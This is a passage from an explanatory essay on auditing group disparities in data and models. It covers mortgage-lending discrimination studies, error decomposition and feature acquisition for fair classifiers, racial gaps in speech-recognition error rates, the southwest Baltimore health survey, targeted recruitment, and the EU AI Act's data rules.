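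They also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that were strictest with white applicants had the largest unexplained racial gaps, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. Strict lenders may have tougher rules about unrecorded features on which minority applicants do worse. Lenders that deny more people could also be using more discretion, some of it biased. But strict lenders' loans performed better than their recorded features would predict, which fits the first explanation.

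A missing variable as important as credit history was in the 1990 Boston data would account for the new study's entire 2-point gap. In the study as published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues concluded that unobserved risk factors explain at least part of that gap.

The measured gap could also be too small. The study left out applications that people withdrew or never completed, and lenders often gave "incomplete application" as a reason for the excess denials. If loan officers help white applicants more with their paperwork, some unequal treatment would look like a fault in the application.

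The consultancy Cornerstone Research notes in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) that an earlier version of the study explained only 39.8% of the variation in lenders' decisions. That alone doesn't show the gap is false, because unexplained variation creates a false gap only if its causes differ between the groups. It also lists missing variables, such as past bankruptcies and how promptly applicants respond to requests. An economist at a US bank regulator made a similar point about bankruptcies and foreclosures in the 2020 data, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. But both events lower credit scores, so adjusting for the score already removes part of their effect.

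Some lenders report only part of the mortgage data, or none of it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) exempts banks and other deposit-taking lenders with assets of $59 million or less from collecting this data in 2026. Lenders that made fewer than 500 mortgages in each of the previous two years don't have to report the newer fields, such as credit scores. In May 2026 the bureau cut back a separate rule, taking effect in 2028, on small-business loans. Lenders won't have to report prices or their reasons for denials under that rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. An auditor who finds a racial gap in small-business loans will have to ask the lenders for their reasons, as the Boston researchers did.

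### More people, more variables or a different model

Developers of prediction models face a similar choice when their model makes more mistakes for one group. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag split each group's error rate into three parts:

- Noise, $N$, is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features. More variables can reduce it.
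- Bias, $B$, is the extra error that arises because this type of model can't represent the true pattern, for example a straight line fitted to a curve. A more flexible model can reduce it. (The word has its statistical meaning here and doesn't imply prejudice.)
- Variance, $V$, is the extra error that arises because the model depends on which people happened to be in the training data. More people can reduce it.

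The gap between two groups is then

$$\left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

For yes/no predictions, some terms need extra weights, but the remedies are the same.

To estimate the variance, a developer can train the model on more and more people and see where the error rate levels off. Here is an invented lender's model:

| Training examples per group | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Gap |
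|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| 4,000 | 9% | 13% | 4 points |
| 16,000 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 3 points |
| Projected limit | 8% | 10% | 2 points |

Each fourfold increase in the data halves the distance to the limit. With 1,000 examples per group, 4 of the 6 points come from variance, so recruiting more people would help. The other 2 points come from bias or noise, which more people would not remove. To find out which, the developer can try more flexible models. If one brings group B's limit down to 8%, the 2 points were bias. If several very different models all level off at 10%, the cause is probably noise, and the developer has to find new variables.

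The Boston data provide an example of noise. Lenders denied 38.8% of applicants whose debt payments exceeded 40% of their income. A model with only the original disclosure variables predicted a denial rate of 16.2% for these applicants, barely above the 14.0% it predicted for applicants with low debts. Adding the new variables raised the prediction for the high-debt applicants to 32.3%. Adding a million more applications with only the original variables would barely have helped the model tell the two groups apart.

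### Collecting a feature for the worse-served group

The new variable should be one that helps the group with the higher error rate. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, measure how well the recorded features distinguish, say, people who would repay a loan from people who would default. They call this a group's *separability* and define it as

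$$C = -\min_{0<u<1}\,\log \int p_0(x)^{1-u}\,p_1(x)^{u}\,dx$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of the features among defaulters and repayers. If both are normal with the same spread and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, $C$ is $d^2/8$.

Suppose half the people in each group would repay. In group A, a credit score separates repayers from defaulters by 3 standard deviations, so $C$ is 1.125 and the best cut-off gets 6.7% of people wrong. In group B, the score separates them by only 2 standard deviations, perhaps because fewer people in that group have borrowed before, so $C$ is 0.5 and the best cut-off wrongly refuses 15.9% of the people who would repay.

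The lender could lower group B's cut-off until it also refused only 6.7% of the good borrowers in that group. But it would then approve 31% of those in the group who would default, up from 16%. This is the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in the paper's title, and it exists here because the score is less informative for group B.

Now suppose the lender also collects records of rent payments for group B. Among both repayers and defaulters these are unrelated to the credit score, and they separate the two by 2.24 standard deviations. Together the two features separate them by √(2² + 2.24²) = 3, so group B's error rate drops to 6.7% and the trade-off disappears. (Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, has added rent payments to its underwriting software since 2019.)

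Asking only one group for extra documents may be unlawful, and people in that group might well resent it. If the lender collected rent records from everyone and they were equally informative in both groups, group A's error rate would fall to 3.1%. The gap would still be 3.6 points, down from 9.2. The ideal feature therefore adds a lot of information for group B and little for group A.

*Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure for buying data. In each round, the developer finds the group with the lower AUC and buys the feature that would most raise that group's AUC. Buying every feature from one data vendor would cost more than $15 per person, but the vendor can calculate the summary statistics the method needs before the developer buys anything. In tests on data about re-arrest and hospital readmission, the procedure narrowed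 the gap with only a modest loss of overall AUC. Picking whichever feature most reduced the gap worked much worse, because a feature can keep two groups equal without improving the predictions for either.

### When the groups really differ

Poe and El Mestari (2023) object in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that better data can't make different groups alike. They argue that if two groups differ in the population, their outcomes will differ "no matter how they are measured". An accurate model will reproduce the difference, and forcing equal outcomes makes it less accurate.

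Poe and El Mestari's objection is right about decision rates. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, a lender with perfect information would approve 80% and 60%, a demographic parity gap of 20 points. But that lender would make no mistakes in either group, so the gap in error rates would be zero. Poe and El Mestari treat both gaps as versions of the same idea of fairness, but their objection applies only to the gap in decision rates. Dutta and colleagues are concerned with the gap in error rates, and they assume in their main analysis that the same share of each group would repay.

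Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if US mortgage lenders had followed the underwriting software, which doesn't use race, they would still have denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. Collecting more variables helps an auditor judge whether lenders treat similar applicants alike, but it doesn't reduce the differences in credit scores and debts that produce this gap. Some of those differences may result from earlier discrimination.

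## Speech recordings and a Baltimore survey: sampling comparable people

The Boston researchers could ask lenders for the missing variables because the applicants were already on file. But if one group has nobody comparable to the people in the other, neither extra variables nor reweighting helps. The analyst has to find new people, as researchers have done in speech recognition and public health.

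### Five speech recognisers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech-to-text software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their recordings came from two collections of interviews by linguists. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, both in California. To varying degrees, the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation.

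The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the *word error rate*,

$$WER = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. If someone says "we met at the station" and the software writes "we met the nation", it has deleted one word and substituted another, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

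The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds, which gave 4,445 clips from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers. They estimated propensity scores from age, gender and clip length, then paired clips from the two groups that had almost identical scores. This left 2,141 clips per group, from all 73 Black speakers but only 42 of the 51 white speakers.

| Word error rate | Black speakers | White speakers |
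|---|---|---|
| Average of the five systems | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft (best) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (worst) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, average of the five | 41% | 21% |
| Women, average of the five | 30% | 17% |

The transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips had at least half their words wrong, which could make them useless.

The published standard errors, about 0.4 points for each average, are too small. They appear to treat the clips as independent, although each speaker contributed dozens. In the worst case, all of a speaker's clips would have the same error rate, and the samples would effectively be 73 and 42 people. The standard error of the 16-point gap would then be roughly 3.6 points, still less than a quarter of the gap, so chance is a poor explanation.

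### What the matching could not remove

Every Black speaker lived in the eastern United States and every white speaker in California. A propensity model that included the city would have given everyone a score of 0 or 1, and this separation, unlike the one in Adult, would have been real. The interviews also came from different projects, and the Princeville ones were recorded on cassette tape in 2004.

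Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged these limits and looked for clues in the data. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 of the Black speakers' clips.

| Place | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 | 38% | 19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 | 31% | 8.8 |
| Rochester | 13 | 20% | 4.7 |
| Sacramento | 17 | 18% | not counted |
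| Humboldt County | 25 | 15% | not counted |

The most useful comparison is between Washington and Rochester. Both sets of interviews come from the same project and were recorded digitally in 2016, yet the error rate was 11 points higher in Washington, where people used more dialect features. Rochester's rate was close to Sacramento's. This suggests that dialect matters more than the choice of project, though 13 speakers is a small sample. Princeville is weaker evidence because its speakers used the most dialect features and its recordings were also the oldest.

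The gap could have come from what people said or how they said it. Vocabulary can't explain it, since about 98.7% of the Black speakers' words and 98.6% of the white speakers' words were in Google's vocabulary. The researchers also measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of plausible next words according to a language model. Under GPT-2, perplexity averaged 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, so the Black speakers' wording was easier to predict.

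They then compared 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the". In each pair, a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same words. The average error rate was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. The ratio of the Black speakers' error rate to the white speakers' ranged from about 1.5 for Google to 2.3 for Apple.

The second match removes differences in wording, so the gap must come from the sound, which includes the room and the microphone as well as the accent. Matching phrases doesn't make the rooms and microphones equal. The researchers blamed the systems' acoustic models, which had probably been trained on too few Black speakers. That is the most likely explanation, but better evidence would require recording both groups in the same way.

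### Recordings under common conditions

In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a dataset of this kind, Fair-Speech. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands on mobile devices. Everyone responded in their own words to the same sort of prompt, such as one asking how they would search for a song. Participants reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language.

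The table gives word error rates for OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, a 2022 system, and for a Meta system trained on over two million hours of social media video.

| Group | Speakers | Whisper large-v2 | Meta's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 82 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Black | 180 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Hispanic | 63 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Native American | 105 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
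| Pacific Islander | 22 | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| White | 124 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Both columns use the same recordings, but the gap between Black and white speakers drops from 5.6 points with Whisper to 0.9 with the larger Meta system. Noisier recordings from Black speakers would probably have raised both systems' error rates, so Whisper itself seems to cause much of its gap. A smaller Meta system had error rates of 14.2% for Black speakers and 6.3% for white speakers. The larger one had far more training data and about six times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

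Sharing the same prompts doesn't make the groups alike in other ways. In Fair-Speech, many more of the Black speakers' recordings come from men than from women, and Whisper's error rate was 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women. If errors depended only on gender, every ethnic group's rate would lie between those two figures, but the rate for Black speakers was 9.5%. The rates for age, income and language groups were all below 7.5%, so none of these features can explain the result for Black speakers alone either, although a combination, such as being both male and middle-aged, might.

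Veliche and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for some speakers being harder to transcribe than others. With it, they estimated that Meta's larger system had an error rate about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, although the raw rates differ by only about a fifth. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of this system's gap is uncertain.

The speakers in Fair-Speech, now a common test set, chose their own words, as *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) confirms. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) uses the set to compare several newer speech models by ethnicity, but it mistakenly describes the speakers as reading identical sentences, which would keep word choice from affecting the results. One group may have used longer commands or more unusual song titles, and an auditor should check for this before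 attributing a gap between groups to acoustics.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* measures fairness as the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. Calculated from the table, this ratio is 2.6 for Whisper and 1.5 for Meta's system. The ratio is sensitive to small groups, because with seven groups the highest and lowest rates will differ by chance alone. The benchmark leaves out groups of fewer than 50. If that means 50 recordings, two people would be enough for a group to be included, since each speaker in Fair-Speech contributed about 45.

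*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* points out that Fair-Speech also lacks children and old people, whose speech differs physically from other people's, and has few speakers for most first languages. Another set of smart-speaker commands, from the audio company Sonos, has more speakers: about 170,000 recordings from 1,038 people, according to *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026). It has labels for gender, age and dialect but not ethnicity.

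### When segregation removes the comparable people

Researchers can give every speaker the same prompts, but they can't assign people to neighbourhoods. In much of the United States, Black and white people with similar incomes live in different places, with different shops, housing and clinics. Epidemiologists use the term *structural confounding* when this kind of social sorting leaves almost nobody in some combinations of group and living conditions.

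In 2010, Lynne Messer, Michael Oakes and Susan Mason studied preterm births in two North Carolina counties. Their models gave estimates for Black and white women at every level of neighbourhood deprivation, with ordinary-looking confidence intervals. Simple tables then showed that many of these estimates were based on no data.

Often the combinations are rare but do occur. *Neighborhood Disinvestment and Racial Disparities in Early Hypertension Onset Among Women* followed 15,313 American women, whose average age was 64 at the start, and sorted their neighbourhoods into three levels of disinvestment.

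| Neighbourhood disinvestment | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,185 (16.7%) | 3,980 (48.3%) |
| Moderate | 2,391 (33.8%) | 2,763 (33.6%) |
| High | 3,503 (49.5%) | 1,491 (18.1%) |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.32, so about a third of the Black women would have to be in a different cell for the distributions to match. Every cell still has more than a thousand women, which is plenty for a comparison on this feature alone. The comparison becomes much harder if the analyst also wants to match the women on income, education and age.

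Broad bands can also hide a lack of overlap. By the end of the study, 82.7% of the Black women and 62.2% of the white women had hypertension, a gap of 20.5 points. If every woman had the average rate for her neighbourhood's band, the gap would be about 6 points. Neighbourhoods may explain more than that, because two women in the "high" band may live on very different streets.

### Southwest Baltimore

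Thomas LaVeist, a researcher on racial health differences, and his colleagues looked for a place where Black and white people already lived in similar conditions. They chose census tracts (areas of a few thousand residents) by three rules:

- At least 35% of residents were Black and at least 35% were white.
- The Black median income was between 0.85 and 1.15 times the white median income.
- The same limits applied to the ratio of the shares of adults who had finished high school.

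Two neighbouring tracts in southwest Baltimore met the criteria. Both groups were poor, with a median household income of about $24,000. In 2003, interviewers surveyed 1,489 adults there, about 42% of the adult population, and measured their blood pressure. About 59% of those surveyed were Black.

*Environmental and Socio-Economic Factors as Contributors to Racial Disparities in Diabetes Prevalence* (2009) compared the Baltimore diabetes results with those from a national survey from the same year. The team made similar comparisons for hypertension in 2008 and for obesity among women in 2010. The table shows Black people's adjusted odds relative to white people's, with 95% intervals.

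| Outcome | National surveys | Southwest Baltimore |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.61 (1.26 to 2.04) | 1.07 (0.71 to 1.58) |
| Hypertension | 2.01 (1.63 to 2.48) | 1.42 (1.09 to 1.86) |
| Obesity, women | 1.99 (1.71 to 2.32) | 1.25 (0.90 to 1.75) |

All three differences are smaller in Baltimore, and only the one for hypertension is still significant. However, a loss of significance doesn't by itself show that a difference shrank. A direct test of the two odds ratios for diabetes gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could account for the change. The p-values are about 0.045 for hypertension and 0.01 for obesity.

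The diabetes gap closed because the white residents had a higher rate of diabetes than white people nationally. Among Black people, 10.4% had diabetes nationally and 10.5% in southwest Baltimore. Among white people, the figures were 6.6% and 10.1%. We would expect this pattern if a poor neighbourhood harms everyone in it, and LaVeist and his colleagues concluded that living conditions cause a meaningful part of the national gap.

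Another explanation is that healthier white people had left. White Americans have had more choice about where to live, so those who remained in a poor part of Baltimore may have been unusual. They smoked more than their Black neighbours, for example, and may also have differed in ways the survey didn't record. Kruskal raised a similar objection about Berkeley. A similar survey in another city, or one that recorded why people had moved in or stayed, would help to tell these explanations apart.

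The design also limits whom the results describe. Few American neighbourhoods are both racially mixed and equal in income, and this one was poor. The survey provides no evidence about Black and white people in rich suburbs, or about how segregation affects people who live in segregated places. Silber's matched cancer patients included Black women from many regions, but the records didn't describe their living conditions in as much detail.

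### How many people to recruit

Suppose an analyst needs $m$ people from one group who have counterparts in the other, and a share $p$ of the group qualifies. Recruiting at random from the group takes, on average,

$$n = \frac{m}{p}$$

people. To find 400 Black women in low-disinvestment neighbourhoods at the rate in the hypertension study, the analyst would have to recruit 400/0.167 = 2,395 Black women, of whom 1,995 would live elsewhere. For a 95% chance of reaching 400, the number rises to about 2,580. If only 30% of the women in those neighbourhoods also match on income, $p$ falls to 5% and the average rises to about 8,000.

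If the study already has $n_0$ people from the group, the extra numbers are

$$\text{random: } \frac{m}{p} - n_0 \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } m - p\,n_0$$

Of the 500 Black women already in the study, about 84 live in low-disinvestment neighbourhoods. The analyst needs 1,895 more women if recruitment is random, but only 317 if it targets those neighbourhoods. The ratio between the two numbers is always $1/p$, here 6, where $p$ is the share of Black women who live in low-disinvestment neighbourhoods. Targeting therefore reduces recruitment most when the groups overlap least.

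Adding people to a much larger group barely improves the precision of a comparison. Suppose a study compares 4,000 white women with 100 Black women, and about 20% of each group has the outcome. The 95% margin of error on the gap is 7.9 percentage points. Recruiting another 4,000 white women leaves it at 7.9, while recruiting another 100 Black women reduces it to 5.7.

Recruiters can easily target people when the qualifying feature is public, such as the racial mix and income of a census tract. Otherwise, they can ask a short screening question first. If a question costs $5 and a full interview costs $100, interviewing all 2,395 women costs about $240,000. Asking all of them where they live and interviewing only the 400 who qualify costs about $52,000.

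*FairLENS* (2024), a speech dataset for testing transcription in law enforcement, recruited participants in several rounds. It counted the recordings from each subgroup along the way and collected more from subgroups that had too few. It also aimed for balance across combinations of features, which would have prevented the shortage of Black women's recordings in Fair-Speech.

The recruiter should select people by the features to be matched, never by the outcome, so a diabetes study shouldn't recruit through a diabetes clinic. Because a targeted sample deliberately overrepresents rare kinds of people, the analyst can't use it to estimate citywide rates without weighting it back to the population.

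### Privacy, burden and group labels

Targeted recruitment places the greatest burden on the people who are hardest to find. In southwest Baltimore, interviewers asked two in five adults about their health, and anyone familiar with the two tracts knows whom the results describe. If researchers keep returning to the few places that suit their designs, the same residents will bear that burden each time. Paying residents helps, as does telling them in advance what they will get out of the study.

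People in small groups are also easy to identify, even without names. Fair-Speech has 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers. Its four age bands, two genders and three income bands make 24 combinations, so some of the 17 probably have a combination that no one else in the group has. Anyone who knows them might also recognize their voices.

Auditors need group labels, but people may fear that the labels they provide will be misused. Meta's participants consented to research use of their recordings and demographic details, and Meta's user agreement forbids building models that predict the demographic labels. Read literally, that would rule out propensity scores for ethnicity, but an auditor could still match exactly on age band and gender.

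Not collecting demographic labels protects privacy but makes an audit almost impossible. Collecting them only from volunteers is a compromise, but the few users who volunteer may not resemble the rest, a problem Google had in 2019.

### The European Union's rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act addresses both the quality of data and the use of sensitive labels. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A smart speaker that plays music would not normally count as high-risk, but software that scores recorded job interviews probably would.

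The EU amended the act in July 2026. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the places and settings of that use. Providers must also:

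- record where the data came from and what they assume it measures
- examine it for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fill them.

A sample like the Baltimore one would not be representative of a whole country. But the article lets providers combine datasets to meet the requirements, so a provider could pair a representative test set with a targeted one.

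The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

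The amendment also moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which already applies. European law treats ethnicity and health, but not age or sex, as special categories of data that organisations may process only on limited grounds. Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. The provider must restrict access, use safeguards such as pseudonyms, keep the data from other parties, document why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

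The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one extends the permission, on the same conditions, to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. It doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The European Union gives the example of scoring tools used to decide who gets a public permit.

The conditions protect the people in the data, but if no other party may have access, an outside auditor can't easily repeat the analysis. Nobody can repeat it after the provider deletes the labels. A public dataset like Fair-Speech would need a different legal basis, most likely the participants' explicit consent.

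Article 10 also does not define "sufficiently representative" in numbers. Technical standards could make the term more precise, but the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.
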